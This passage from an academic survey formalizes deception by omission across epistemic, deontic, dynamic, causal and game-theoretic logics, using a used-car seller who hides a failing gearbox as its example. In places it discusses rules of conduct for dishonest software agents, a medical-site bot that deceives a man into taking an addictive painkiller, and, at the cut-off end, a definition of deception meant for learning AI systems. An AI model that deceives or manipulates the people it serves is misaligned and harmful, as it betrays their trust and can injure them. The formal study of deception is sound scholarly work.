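2. She believes that he has not told her so: B_b¬C_ab¬p.
3. By axiom K, she believes that the gearbox is not failing: B_b p.

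Silence can give someone a new belief in this way. She treats the seller's silence as evidence but not the rival's, because she never expected to hear from the rival. The same reasoning applies to the employer who assumes that applicants with a record disclose it. Step 2 has to be assumed separately, because BIC has no axiom stating that hearers are aware of what others do or do not communicate to them.

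McGrath rejects an account of causation by omission that relies on what it is reasonable to expect. In her example, Larry promises to water the plant, intends to let it die, and fabricates evidence that Iris will water it. It is then reasonable to expect Iris to water the plant, but her failure to do so is not the cause of its death. The objection has less force against the three steps above. If the seller persuades the buyer that his partner always reports faults, the partner's silence does convince her that there is no fault. The partner deceives her only if he knows about the fault and intends his silence to convince her.

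This account covers only beliefs that rest on the silence. If the buyer's brother has convinced her that the gearbox is sound, and she has never wondered whether the seller would correct her, step 1 is false. The seller and the rival both knowingly leave her in error. The difference seems to be that the seller ought to have told her.

### Adding a duty to speak

On Carson's view, withholding information is wrong when there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to provide it. A householder who does not tell a robber where the valuables are withholds information and does nothing wrong. Sakama and colleagues admit that BIC can't express obligation. The obvious remedy is to add the operator O, "it ought to be that", with arrows of its own. Jones and Firozabadi applied it to the gearbox itself, but here it applies to the seller's speech:

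¬C_ab¬p ∧ B_a¬p ∧ I_aB_b p ∧ O C_ab¬p ∧ (¬C_ab¬p ⇒ B_b p)

The seller ought to tell the buyer that the gearbox is failing. He doesn't, because he wants her to think it is sound, and as a result she thinks so. The formula is false of the rival and the householder if neither has a duty to speak. It is true of a mechanic hired by the buyer to inspect the car who keeps quiet as a favour to the seller. The formula states the duty separately from the causal claim because an omission can be a cause even when there is no duty to act. In McGrath's example, a hit man's failure to shoot his target is a cause of the target's boarding a plane, though the hit man had no duty to shoot.

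The new clause has drawbacks, the first of which concerns what agents know about themselves. In BIC, whoever withholds information believes that he is withholding it. The enlarged formula has this property only if agents also know their duties, which requires a further axiom, O C_ab¬p ⊃ B_aO C_ab¬p. This axiom makes it impossible to be ignorant of a disclosure law, but dropping it allows a seller to satisfy the duty clause unknowingly.

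Duties can also conflict. An employee may be legally required to tell the buyer the truth but have promised the owner to keep quiet. If O obeys the usual axioms K and D, however, O C_ab¬p and O¬C_ab¬p cannot both be true. McGrath gives a similar case, in which a customer asks a bank teller for the combination of the safe. The teller ought to answer truthfully by the standards of question and answer, but ought not to by the standards of the bank. Labelling each "ought" with its standard removes the contradiction, but the definition must then specify which standards matter.

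McGrath's own solution has this difficulty. She proposes that an omission causes an event if the missing act would have prevented the event and if it would have been *normal* for such an act to prevent it, supposing anything had. "Normal" means what someone or something is supposed to do by some standard in force, which may come from a promise, the design of an alarm clock or even a habit. Barry's omission counts because of his promise, and nothing makes it normal for Carlos to water the plant. If Alan hikes into a forest every week to water a wild plant and forgets one week, his omission is also a cause of its death.

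On this proposal, an omission counts as a cause if it departs from even one standard, whatever the other standards imply. This is too generous in the car sale. It may be normal in the used-car trade for outsiders to mind their own business, but the rival's silence still counts as a cause because common decency includes warning people about dangerous cars.

A duty clause also makes deception depend on local rules. Suppose two countries differ only in whether private sellers must disclose faults. A seller in each country keeps quiet for the same reason, and their buyers form the same false belief. Only the seller who must disclose faults satisfies the formula. Sakama and colleagues want to establish whether dishonesty occurred while leaving open whether it was justified, but the duty clause makes the first question depend partly on ethics or law. The definition would also be circular if the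 seller ought to speak *because* keeping quiet would deceive the buyer, since the duty is supposed to help define deception.

### Deriving the duty

A logic that derived the duty from something else would avoid the circle. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) attempts this for duties in general by formalizing Kant's principle that one should act only on a maxim that one could will everyone to follow. The logic's *Causes* operator can take either "a does x" or "a does not do x" as its first argument, so omissions can be causes by definition. Olson notes that philosophers dispute this, but argues that failing to help a drowning child clearly matters morally.

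A maxim has the form "I will do (or omit) this for that purpose". To test one, the agent imagines that everyone with the same purpose behaves in the same way, and checks whether her own maxim would still make sense. Olson's example of an omission is Karli, who never helps others so that she can have time for leisure:

1. Everyone wants leisure, so in the imagined world nobody helps anyone, including Karli.
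2. No rational agent can live without some help from others, so Karli wills a world in which she is not alive.
3. Willing anything requires being alive, so she also wills that she is alive.

The contradiction makes the maxim impermissible, and Olson concludes that Karli must help someone at some time.

The same method can be applied to the seller whose maxim is "I will not tell buyers about faults, in order to sell my cars". If buyers take silence as a good sign only because sellers usually report faults, they would stop doing so if every seller kept quiet. His maxim then fails in the same way as a false promise does in another of Olson's proofs. But if the buyer trusts her brother and draws no conclusion from the seller's silence, the silence would work just as well if every seller kept quiet, and this argument yields no contradiction. The derivation therefore produces a duty only where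 the buyer's expectation already explained the deception, not in the case that seemed to need one.

Olson's operators also do not simply carry over to BIC. His obligations apply to maxims, so his formal conclusion is that Karli must help someone *in order to have leisure*. The seller's duty to disclose would similarly be a duty to disclose in order to sell cars, whereas O C_ab¬p requires him to speak whatever his purpose. The causal operator is also weak, because the only rule for drawing conclusions from "x causes y" gives the material conditional "if x, then y". A causal law about silence would imply that the buyer believes the gearbox is sound whenever the seller does not tell her about it, which is false if the mechanic tells her. The law also does not imply that anyone kept quiet, so unlike ⇒ it does not express what a particular silence caused.

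### Adding and removing facts

Logic programming, in which a program draws conclusions from facts and rules, offers a different way to contrast lying with silence. Sakama's *Dishonest Reasoning by Abduction* (2011) gives agents such programs and a stock of disinformation. As Heidenreich explains it, an agent may ignore part of what it knows and add disinformation to reach its goal. It lies if it believes some of the added information is false. It bullshits if it adds information but believes none of it false. It withholds if it leaves something out and adds nothing.

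In ordinary logic, taking away a premise never yields a new conclusion, so it would be puzzling how leaving out a fact could give anyone a false belief. Logic programs allow it through negation as failure, in which "not x" holds whenever the program cannot derive x. Suppose the buyer reasons with this rule:

sound ← not fault

Under a default rule, the buyer concludes that the gearbox is sound if there is no fault on record. She can derive "sound" if the seller leaves out the fault, but not if he reports it. The rule supports the same conclusion as her belief that he would tell her about a fault, but later information can override it. Sakama calls it deductive dishonesty when an agent misleads another into a wrong conclusion, and abductive dishonesty when an agent keeps another from finding the right explanation. For example, the seller's dishonesty is abductive if the buyer hears grinding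 and blames the cold weather because he has not mentioned the gearbox.

This approach describes what information the buyer lacks but not who is responsible. The fault is off the record equally because the seller, the mechanic and the rival each left it out. Heidenreich notes that the definition of lying has no notion of success. This approach has none either, so the question of whose silence caused the buyer's belief does not arise.

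The approach can also treat withholding information as honest. In *A Logical Formulation for Negotiation Among Dishonest Agents* (Sakama, Son and Pontelli, 2011), a seller of digital cameras knows that one model is of poor quality. An offer counts as deceptive if it relies on a lie, unreliable if it relies on bullshit, and honest if it relies on neither. One offer that counts as honest is to sell the poor camera to a student at a low price without mentioning its quality.

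Under Sakama's rules of conduct for dishonest agents, withholding is likewise better than bullshit, and bullshit is better than lies. The 2014 paper ranks half-truths above withholding, on the grounds that the speaker at least says something he believes. Taken literally, its advice never to withhold information when a half-truth would do is impossible to follow, because every half-truth withholds information (Proposition 4.24). The formal version avoids this problem by comparing only telling and withholding the same sentence. Even so, it is doubtful that the seller who hands over the service receipt behaves better than the one who says nothing, since he has left out the same fact and also given the buyer a reason not to look for it.

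## Causal rules with time, and why announcements miss silence

The definitions so far describe a single moment, but a sale changes what the buyer believes. Dynamic epistemic logic treats a statement as an event that turns a model of everyone's beliefs before the statement into a model of their beliefs after it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) describes the field as the study of modal logics of model change.

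### One lie, one update

The model again has two worlds. In w1, the actual world, the gearbox is failing, and in w2 it is sound. The seller knows which world he is in. The buyer is undecided, so her arrows run from each world to both worlds.

It is tempting to model "the gearbox is sound" as an event that can happen only where the gearbox is sound. But then the lie cannot happen at all, as van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, in *On the Logic of Lying*, point out, because the actual world does not meet the condition. They use two events instead, and give the events arrows of their own:

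| Event | Where it can happen | What the seller takes it for | What the buyer takes it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | where B_a¬p is true | a lie | an honest statement |
| Honest statement | where p is true | an honest statement | an honest statement |

Each world in the new model pairs an old world with an event that can happen there. An agent's arrow links two of these pairs if the agent has an arrow between their worlds and another between their events.

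1. The lie can happen only in w1 and the honest statement only in w2, so two pairs survive: (w1, lie) and (w2, honest statement).
2. The buyer's arrow from (w1, lie) leads to (w2, honest statement), since she thought w2 possible and takes the lie for an honest statement. It does not lead back to (w1, lie), because she does not recognise the lie.
3. The seller's arrow from each pair leads back to that pair.

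The lie produces the same arrows that were assumed for the deceived buyer in the two-world model at the start, where she believed p and he did not.

The method does not work for every hearer. If the buyer is certain that the gearbox is failing, her only arrow from w1 leads back to w1, and the update removes it. With no arrows left, she believes everything, including contradictions, and axiom D fails. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues note that even a true announcement does this to a hearer who wrongly believed it was false. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* therefore separates three kinds of hearer. One believes whatever she hears, even if this makes her beliefs inconsistent. A more sceptical hearer ignores anything that contradicts her beliefs, and a third revises her beliefs so that she can accept it consistently.

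Chow (2020) objects in *Extending Dynamic Epistemic Logic to Express Misinformation* that the standard logic cannot express misinformation, trust or intention. The objection about misinformation applies where an event must have true content, which the two-event lie does not require. The objections about trust and intention are fair, because each kind of hearer has a fixed policy of trust and *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* deliberately leaves intention out.

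### Lying, bluffing and truthful telling

*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* calls the statement that p truthful if the speaker believes p, a lie if the speaker believes ¬p, and a bluff if the speaker believes neither. A bluff is what Sakama, Caminada and Herzig call bullshit, except that their definition also requires the intention. "Truthful" here means sincere, so a truthful statement can be false.

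Sakama's *A Formal Account of Deception* (2015) builds on this framework and distinguishes deception by lying, by bluffing and by truthful telling. The hearer must end up with a false belief, but it need not be a belief in the sentence she heard. Fowler, Thieme and Licato, in *Robotic Misdirection, For Good Causes*, explain two of its axioms. The one for a credulous hearer, who takes the speaker to be sincere, is:

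[¡_a q]B_b p ≡ (B_a¬q ⊃ B_b[!_a q]p)

Here [¡_a q] means "after a lies that q", [!_a q] means "after a truthfully says that q", and ≡ means "if and only if". The left side describes the buyer's belief after the lie. The right side describes what she believed beforehand about the effects of an honest statement. If p is a plain fact about the car, the formula can be simplified further:

1. The seller is in a position to lie, so B_a¬q is true and the right side reduces to B_b[!_a q]p.
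2. Talking does not change the gearbox, and he can truthfully say q only if he believes it. So [!_a q]p amounts to B_a q ⊃ p.
3. The lie that q therefore leaves her believing p exactly when she already believed B_a q ⊃ p.

When q is p itself, she must have thought that if he believed the gearbox was sound, it was. In the service receipt example, q is "the car has had a recent service", and she must have thought that if he believed this, the gearbox was sound. The same condition applies whether he lies, bluffs or tells the truth, because a credulous hearer cannot tell these apart.

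Like the axiom above, the companion axiom for the liar's own beliefs only translates a belief held after the lie into one held before it, and p can be any sentence. It has no hidden assumption that ¬q leads to p, although Fowler and colleagues say it does.

Truthful telling is the doubtful kind of deception. It covers the seller with the receipt, but also his assistant, who sincerely and wrongly says that the gearbox is sound. Fowler and colleagues adopt a definition of Mahon's that they think is the closest to Sakama's. It requires that the deceiver not believe the falsehood, which excludes the assistant but still covers the seller.

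### An event of saying nothing

All three kinds require an announcement, so none of them covers a seller who keeps quiet. Even what Fowler and colleagues call a lie by omission contains a statement. For example, someone accused of eating a colleague's ham sandwich replies only "I'm a vegetarian" and lets the accuser infer that the speaker didn't eat it.

One could add an event of saying nothing. If it can happen anywhere and everyone recognises it, though, each old world forms one pair with it, all the arrows stay as they were, and nobody's beliefs change. For silence to have an effect, the buyer has to mistake one silence for another:

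| Event | Where it can happen | What the buyer takes it for |
|---|---|---|
| Silence about a known fault | where B_a¬p is true | silence with no fault to report |
| Silence with no fault to report | where B_a¬p is false | silence with no fault to report |

The update is now the same as for the lie, and an undecided buyer ends up believing p. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* gives a similar case, the muddy children puzzle. Children who can see mud on one another's foreheads, but not on their own, must step forward once they know that they are muddy. A child who knows and stays put misleads the others. Philosophers deny that an omission can be a lie, but the paper says it can be ("Wrong, says the computer scientist") if the protocol is common knowledge.

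That condition limits the repair to buyers who expect sellers to report faults. For a buyer whom her brother has already convinced, what matters is that an admission would have changed her mind, which the logic can express for a hearer who revises her beliefs:

B_a¬p ∧ B_b p ∧ [!_a ¬p]B_b¬p

This formula is also true of a seller who is about to confess, because it describes what an admission would do but cannot express that the seller never made one.

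Icard tries to define omission directly, for a story told by the logician Raymond Smullyan. On 1 April 1925, Smullyan's brother Emile promised to deceive him that day and then did nothing. Raymond waited until late at night for a trick, so Emile had deceived him. In Icard's definitions, commission leads to a result if *some* statement would produce it, and omission leads to it if *no* statement would. Omission is then the negation of commission, which Icard considers intuitive.

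The definition has strange consequences in the car sale. Suppose the result is that the gearbox is failing and the buyer believes it is sound. If the gearbox is in fact sound, no statement can produce this result, so the definition implies that she has been deceived by omission about a fault that does not exist. If the gearbox is failing and somebody could still persuade her to trust it, she counts as deceived by commission before anyone has spoken. Emile's silence worked because of what Raymond expected, but the definition of omission does not mention expectations.

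Later work covered more kinds of events, but still not silence. In *Beyond the Spell*, Icard and Fervari (2024) use atomic sentences to represent what each agent observes, separately from what the agent believes, and let actions change both. They model the French Drop, a trick in which a magician pretends to pass a coin from her left hand to her right. Keeping the coin hidden in her left palm is dissimulation, which hides something real, and the fake pass is simulation, which shows something unreal. A seller who parks the car over oil leaked from its gearbox also dissimulates.

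Icard and Fervari distinguish such hiding from withholding, which was not possible with the BIC formula for withholding. But their logic uses only four types of action, each either genuine or deceptive and either verbal or visual, and doing nothing is not one of them.

### Rules that supply causes

Sakama (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Speech Acts*, replaces the updates with rules that link speech acts, beliefs and the truth of sentences. Sakama (2021), in *Deception in Epistemic Causal Logic*, uses such rules to define deception and adds omission as a fourth kind. The rules come from the nonmonotonic causal theories of Enrico Giunchiglia and colleagues (2004). A rule has the form

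φ ⇐ ψ

and means that there is a cause for φ to be true if ψ is true. Despite the similar arrow, it is not the consequence operator ⇒ written backwards. The statement p ⇒ q is about one particular sale, while a rule belongs to the description of how sales work and applies only when its right side is true.

A model has to make every atomic sentence true or false, and it must leave nothing uncaused. To test a candidate:

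1. Find all the rules whose right side is true in the candidate.
2. Collect their left sides.
3. The candidate is a model if it is the only assignment of truth values that makes everything in the collection true.

Suppose the only atomic sentence is r, "the radio is on", and the only rule is r ⇐ r. If r is true, the rule supplies a cause for r, and the test succeeds. If r is false, the collection is empty, so it does not settle whether r is true, and the test fails. The rule therefore makes r true by default, whereas the material conditional r ⊃ r rules out nothing. If we add the rule ¬r ⇐ ⊤, where ⊤ is always true, the only model is one where the radio is off. Adding a rule can therefore remove a conclusion, which makes these theories nonmonotonic.

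Beliefs carry time stamps. B_b^t p means that b believes p at time t, and the theory treats the whole expression as one atomic sentence. Sakama sorts deceptions by whether the speaker says anything and whether he believes it. With C for communication as before, q for what the seller says and p for the false belief, the four kinds look like this:

| Kind | The seller at time t | The buyer at time t+1 |
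|---|---|---|
| By lying | B_a^t ¬q ∧ C_ab^t q | believes p because he said q |
| By bluffing | ¬B_a^t q ∧ ¬B_a^t ¬q ∧ C_ab^t q | believes p because he said q |
| By truthful telling | B_a^t q ∧ C_ab^t q | believes p because he said q |
| By omission | B_a^t ¬p ∧ ¬C_ab^t ¬p | believes p because he did not say ¬p |

In every row p must be false, a condition that most of the earlier definitions lacked. The rules have to supply the "because".

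### The silent sale from t to t+1

The buyer arrives believing that the gearbox is sound, and the seller keeps quiet. Six rules describe the sale:

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬p ⇐ ⊤ | The gearbox is failing. |
| B_a^t ¬p ⇐ ⊤ | The seller believes that it is failing. |
| B_b^t p ⇐ ⊤ | The buyer believes that it is sound. |
| ¬C_ab^t ¬p ⇐ ¬C_ab^t ¬p | By default, the seller does not admit the fault. |
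| B_b^(t+1) p ⇐ B_b^t p ∧ ¬C_ab^t ¬p | If she believes p and he does not admit the fault, she goes on believing p. |
| ¬B_b^(t+1) p ⇐ C_ab^t ¬p | If he admits the fault, she stops believing p. |

The rules with ⊤ settle three of the five atomic sentences. Two questions remain, which leaves four candidates:

| Does he admit the fault at t? | Does she believe p at t+1? | Is this a model? |
|---|---|---|
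| no | yes | Yes. The default causes his silence, and his silence with her earlier belief causes her later one. |
| no | no | No. The rules supply a cause for her to believe p. |
| yes | yes | No. The rules supply a cause for her not to believe p. |
| yes | no | No. Nothing causes him to admit the fault. |

In the only model, the seller keeps quiet and she drives away deceived. Her later belief comes from a rule with his silence on the right side, so this is deception by omission. If we add C_ab^t ¬p ⇐ ⊤, he confesses, and the only model is the one in the last row.

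The time stamps remove several earlier difficulties. A buyer who acquires the belief satisfies ¬B_b^t p ∧ B_b^(t+1) p, and one who keeps it satisfies B_b^t p ∧ B_b^(t+1) p, so the distinction no longer depends on choosing between E_a and F_a. The definition of a half-truth can require that the speaker, before speaking, thinks the hearer is unconvinced. The models can also be computed, because Sakama translates the 2017 theories into answer set programming, a kind of logic programming whose solvers search for models automatically.

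### Intention, intermediaries and oneself

Sakama defines intentional deception as deception accompanied by the intention to deceive. The rules for the buyer's belief should not include this intention. If the fifth rule required the seller to intend her to go on believing p, her belief would have no cause when the seller merely forgot to speak, even though she hears nothing whether he forgot or meant to deceive her.

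Indirect deception happens when false information passes from person to person. Suppose the seller lies to the buyer's brother, c, who believes him and honestly repeats it to her:

- B_c^(t+1) p ⇐ C_ac^t p
- C_cb^(t+1) p ⇐ B_c^(t+1) p
- B_b^(t+2) p ⇐ C_cb^(t+1) p

Once we add the lie, C_ac^t p ⇐ ⊤, the rules imply that it reaches the buyer two steps later. The brother believed what he said, but he would still count as deceiving her by truthful telling unless the definition also requires that he not believe p or that he intend to deceive.

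Following chains of rules has another drawback. When the mechanic's shouted warning provokes the seller's lie, a chain of rules runs from the shout through the lie to the buyer's belief. The mechanic spoke sincerely and does not believe p, yet the chain classifies him as a deceiver by truthful telling. Requiring an intention to deceive removes that classification, but his shout still counts as a cause of the buyer's belief.

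In self-deception, the same person is both deceiver and deceived. Sakama quotes the philosopher Raphael Demos, for whom it involves "an inner conflict, perhaps the existence of contradiction". BIC excludes it, since the person would have to believe p and ¬p at once. With time stamps, B_a^t ¬p and B_a^(t+1) p are compatible. The rules can therefore describe a seller who writes "gearbox checked, sound" in the car's logbook, forgets that he made it up, and believes the entry when he reads it a year later.

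It is less clear that they describe the conflict Demos had in mind. If the old belief persists, the man believes both p and ¬p at t+1. The theory permits this because the two beliefs are unrelated atomic sentences. If the modeller forbids inconsistent beliefs, the theory has a model only if the new belief cancels the old one, in which case the man has merely changed his mind.

Andrew Jones (2015), whom Sakama also cites, uses KD as the logic of belief to describe a group of self-deceptive positions consistently. Without axioms 4 and 5, a man can believe that the gearbox is failing and also believe that he believes it is sound, B_a¬p ∧ B_aB_a p. KD45 rules this out. Jones's account represents inner conflict better than a change of mind does, and it needs a belief operator with its own logic.

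### What the modeller has to write

In a causal theory with belief atoms, the buyer can believe that the gearbox and the tyres are sound without believing that the gearbox is sound, unless the modeller writes a rule linking the two beliefs. The modeller must write another rule for the buyer to conclude anything from the seller's silence, whereas in BIC the buyer could reach that conclusion using axiom K.

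Dropping logical omniscience does have an advantage, because the logic can then describe a seller who deceives a buyer about contract terms that contradict one another. The earlier definitions excluded this case.

Writing causes by hand is the more serious weakness. The fifth rule names the seller's silence as a cause of the buyer's continued belief. Giunchiglia and colleagues have a standard way of making facts persist, and it gives a different rule:

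B_b^(t+1) p ⇐ B_b^t p ∧ B_b^(t+1) p

If she believed p before and still does, her earlier belief is a sufficient cause of her present one. When this rule replaces the fifth, the silent sale and the sale in which the seller confesses each have the same single model as before. The two theories therefore give the same events in both sales, but differ on whether his silence is among the causes of her belief, and so on whether he deceived her by omission.

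The modeller faces the same choice with the mechanic and the spiteful rival. Their silences also count as causes if the modeller adds them to the right side of the fifth rule, but not otherwise. The result of applying the definition therefore depends on who the modeller already thought should have spoken.

Other formalisms keep the rules but represent belief differently. *Honest but Wrong* (2026) uses causal rules without loops, so that each decision leads to exactly one situation, and separates an agent's beliefs about the circumstances from the actual circumstances. One can apply the same rules to both and compare what the seller expected his silence to do with what it did. *Reasoning About Causal Knowledge in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) counts sensing actions, through which an agent learns about the world, as causes of both physical and epistemic effects, and allows an agent to be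 unsure which action caused a result. However, it is a theory of knowledge, so it does not cover a deceived buyer's false belief.

Both persistence rules also imply that the buyer would have stopped believing the gearbox was sound if the seller had admitted the fault. A test that changes his conduct and recomputes her belief therefore gives the same verdict for both theories, although his silence appears in only one of them.

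## Deliberate manipulation and counterfactual causal models

In causal theories, the modeller writes the rules that state which silences cause a belief. Two other approaches use neither such rules nor the operator ⇒. One adds an operator to agency logic for what an agent deliberately brings about. The other describes the sale with equations and computes what the buyer would have done if the seller had acted differently.

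### An operator for deliberate effects

A man crashes his car on purpose to claim the insurance, and someone dies in the crash. He caused the death, but not deliberately. Leturc and Bonnet use this case against an earlier operator by Emiliano Lorini and Giovanni Sartor, under which an agent deliberately sees to every consequence of his action that was not inevitable. They replace it with two operators. The first covers everything that an agent's actions lead to, including side effects, and we write it as [a]p because it behaves like Sergot's operator. The second, E_a^d p, means that p is a deliberate effect of what a does.

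An operator with arrows cannot exclude side effects, because if p is true at every world the arrows reach, so is everything that p implies. E_a^d uses lists instead. At each world, each agent has a list of sets of worlds, one set for each thing the agent deliberately brings about there. Then:

E_a^d p is true at w if and only if the set of worlds where p is true is on a's list at w.

Logicians call this neighbourhood semantics. The axioms restrict what the lists may contain. K_a p means that a knows that p, which implies that p is true. The symbol ⊤ stands for any logical truth.

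| Axiom | In words | Condition on a's list |
|---|---|---|
| ¬E_a^d⊤ | a does not deliberately bring about logical truths | the set of all worlds is never on it |
| E_a^d p ⊃ [a]p | a's actions lead to whatever a deliberately brings about | every set on it contains all the worlds that a's actions leave open |
| (E_a^d p ∧ E_a^d q) ⊃ E_a^d(p ∧ q) | deliberate effects combine | if two sets are on it, so is their overlap |
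| E_a^d p ⊃ K_aE_a^d p | a knows what a deliberately brings about | sets on it at w are on it at every world compatible with what a knows at w |
| ¬E_a^d p ⊃ K_a¬E_a^d p | a knows what a does not deliberately bring about | sets missing from it at w are missing at all those worlds too |

The converse of the third axiom does not hold. In Leturc and Bonnet's example, someone who deliberately eats a hazelnut cake does not deliberately eat the dough and the hazelnuts separately. Also, if deliberate effects could always be split up, any list containing a set would contain every larger set, including the set of all worlds, which the first axiom forbids.

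Leturc and Bonnet prove that the whole system, KBE, is sound and complete, so its axioms prove exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every such model. In a longer version, *Reasoning about manipulation in multi-agent systems* (2022), they explain why they avoid S5, a common logic of knowledge: it implies that people always know what they do not know. Yet their own last two axioms give agents perfect insight into their deliberate effects, which is too much for a theory of deception:

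1. Suppose the seller deliberately convinces the buyer, so that E_a^dB_b p is true.
2. By the fourth axiom, he knows that he does.
3. Whatever he deliberately brings about is true, so he also knows that she believes p.

A seller who watches the buyer drive away, unsure whether she believed him, has therefore not deliberately convinced her, even if his lie worked.

The operator is also too permissive. E_a^d requires only that p be false at some world in the model, whereas Sergot's E_a requires that p might have been false given the situation. Suppose the brother has convinced the buyer of p, and the seller knows that nothing he does will change her mind. The seller's list may still contain the set of worlds where she believes p, as long as the model includes a world where she doesn't, such as one where her brother never spoke. E_a^dB_b p can then be true even though the seller made no difference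 to her belief.

### Manipulation, coercion and deception

For Leturc and Bonnet, a manipulator deliberately uses another person as a means and makes sure that she does not find out. Let q be "the buyer buys the car". Their main definitions are as follows:

| Notion | Formula | In the car sale |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | E_a^d([b]q ∧ ¬K_bE_a^d[b]q) | He deliberately gets her to buy the car, and keeps her from knowing that he is doing so. |
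| Coercion | E_a^d(E_b^d q ∧ K_bE_a^dE_b^d q) | He deliberately gets her to buy it deliberately, and makes sure she knows that he is doing so. |
| Persuasion | E_a^dB_b p | He deliberately gets her to believe that the gearbox is sound. |
| Deception by source concealment | E_a^d(B_b p ∧ ¬K_bE_a^dB_b p) | He does the same, and keeps her from knowing that he is behind it. |
| Deception by credible lie | B_a¬p ∧ E_a^d(B_b p ∧ ¬K_bB_a¬p) | He believes the gearbox is failing, gets her to believe it is sound, and keeps her from knowing what he believes. |

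The full formulas have a further conjunct inside the outer brackets, which can be any formula from a finite set that the agents can reason about. This conjunct is included because a deliberate effect may come only as part of a larger one. As Leturc and Bonnet point out, a proof that nobody manipulated anybody therefore holds only relative to that set. Other variants replace "does not know" with "does not believe", or cover a manipulator who stops the victim from doing something, such as having the car inspected.

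They apply the definition of manipulation to an online seller who tells a customer to trust him and adds that she is free to check for herself. The model has four worlds. In M, he builds up her trust to make her buy, and she buys. In O, she trusts him and buys, but he has not deliberately influenced her. In P, she buys without trusting him and knows that he meant her to. In N, she does not buy.

1. "Her actions lead to a purchase" is true at M, O and P. That set is on the seller's list at M and P but not at O or N, so he deliberately gets her to buy at M and P only.
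2. She can't tell M from O, so at M she does not know that he is doing this.
3. "She does not know it" is true at M, O and N, and that set is on his list at M too.
4. Deliberate effects combine, so the overlap, M and O, is also on his list. The formula for manipulation is therefore true at M.

The formula for coercion is true at P. Leturc and Bonnet describe coercion as influence through pressure, giving the example of a robber with a gun, but the formula has no term for pressure. It also fits a salesman who makes a sale by being open about wanting one.

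The two deception formulas have similar gaps. The formula for source concealment requires neither dishonesty nor a false belief about the gearbox. A seller who correctly believes that the gearbox is sound satisfies it if he gets the buyer's brother to tell her so and hides his own role. The formula for a credible lie doesn't require a statement, so a seller who produces the belief by drugging the buyer's coffee satisfies it.

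The logic handles intermediaries better. If the seller deliberately gets the brother, c, to convince the buyer, then E_a^d[c]B_b p is true. By the second axiom this implies [a][c]B_b p, and since whatever the brother's actions lead to is true, [a]B_b p follows. The seller's actions have led to the buyer's belief, but the theorem does not imply that he deliberately caused it.

Leturc and Bonnet mention deception by omission but do not define it. Their formula for a credible lie is also true of a seller who deliberately keeps quiet, if his silence ensures that the buyer goes on believing p, so the operator does not distinguish silence from speech. With BIC's communication operator added, the formula E_a^d(B_b p ∧ ¬C_ab¬p) would express that he deliberately keeps quiet while she believes p, but not that she believes p because he keeps quiet.

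Brännström, Sakama and Nieves (2025), in *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues*, give withholding a more definite role. They model a conversation as a network of arguments that attack or support one another. A hearer gives up a claim when she believes an argument against it and believes nothing that supports it. A seller can therefore talk the buyer out of her suspicion by blaming the noise on the cold, as long as he also withholds the inspection report that supports her suspicion. But manipulation in this framework requires a change of belief, so it does not cover a seller who leaves the buyer's existing false belief uncorrected. The paper also defines "a intends b to believe p" as "a believes that b will believe p", so every misunderstanding that a speaker foresees counts as intended.

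### Changing a belief to change a choice

A seller usually deceives a buyer because he wants her to buy. Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs*, connect the two steps. Their logic has names for actions and for histories, which are complete courses of future events. Xp means that p will be true at the next step. Their agency operator has the same form as Sergot's, so E_a p is true if p holds in every history where a acts this way but not in every history that is still open. With K_a for what a knows given his own choice, the definitions are:

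- a persuades b that p: K_aE_aXB_b p
- a deceives b that p: K_aE_aXB_b p ∧ B_aX¬p

The deceiver knowingly brings it about that the deceived person will believe p, which the deceiver believes will be false. Neither definition requires p to actually be false.

Each agent's choices depend on its beliefs and on its ranking of histories as good, neutral or bad. An optimist chooses an action whose best outcome is at least as good as that of any other action, while a pessimist compares worst outcomes. Suppose the seller knows that the buyer is an optimist and will be able to buy the car, and he persuades her that buying it may turn out well and that no other choice will. Bonnet and colleagues prove that he then influences her to buy. If she were a pessimist, he would have to persuade her that buying has no bad consequences and that every other choice has some.

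One agent can influence another without changing their beliefs. In the main example, a bot on a medical website persuades a man called John that an addictive painkiller is harmless, and he takes it. His wife then hides the pills. The bot and his wife both influence what John does, but she does it by removing an option.

Bonnet and colleagues call deception malevolent if the deceiver also believes that if b believes p, things will go badly for b. Their "if" is the material conditional, so the deceiver also meets this condition when he expects b to come to harm regardless of what b believes. Under this definition, a man who tells a harmless fib to a friend he thinks is doomed is a malevolent deceiver.

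Unlike Leturc and Bonnet's formulas, this logic can single out silence. It includes doing nothing as an action, "skip", and counts maintaining a belief someone already has as persuasion. Suppose the buyer arrives believing p and considers plausible only the histories in which the seller does nothing.

- If he does nothing, she keeps her belief.
- If he admits the fault, none of her plausible histories are left. The logic then makes every history that she still considers possible plausible. These include the actual one, in which the gearbox is failing, so she stops believing p.

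If he knows all this and believes that the gearbox is failing, he deceives her by doing nothing. Adding that he chooses "skip" marks the case as an omission. But a seller can stay silent about the gearbox without skipping, for example by chatting about the tyres. The revision rule is also crude, because an unexpected whistle from him would have made her lose confidence in the gearbox just as admitting the fault would. And E_a still requires a guarantee, so the formula is false if a mechanic might have spoken up.

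### Equations for the sale

Causal models replace the guarantee with a calculation. *Thinking About Causation* (Barbero, Schulz et al., 2020) sets out the standard apparatus. A model has variables and a structural equation for the value of each variable that depends on others. Three variables are enough to model the sale: the state of the gearbox (G), what the seller does (D_a) and what the buyer does (D_b).

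G → D_a → D_b

The seller can say that the gearbox is sound, say nothing or admit the fault. On the day of the silent sale, the equations are:

- G = failing
- D_a = says nothing, whatever G is
- D_b = leaves if D_a = admits the fault, and otherwise buys

In the solution, she buys. An intervention shows what would have happened if he had spoken up. It replaces the equation for D_a with D_a = admits the fault and keeps the other equations. In the new solution, she leaves. The intervention doesn't change the failing gearbox, because the arrow runs from G to D_a, not from D_a to G.

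The truth condition for ⇒ left open which facts stay fixed when one imagines a different act. In a causal model, everything stays fixed except the altered variable and whatever depends on it. The modeller still has to draw the graph and write the equations.

### Deception in structural causal games

In a game, the players choose some of the equations. A structural causal game has chance variables such as G, decision variables such as D_a and D_b, and utility variables that give each player's payoff. A player chooses a policy, which is a rule for acting on what the player observes, to make the expected payoff as large as possible. Ward and colleagues, who wanted a definition that also applies to learning AI systems, state in 2023 that a deceives b about p if:

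1. a intends to bring about b's decision,
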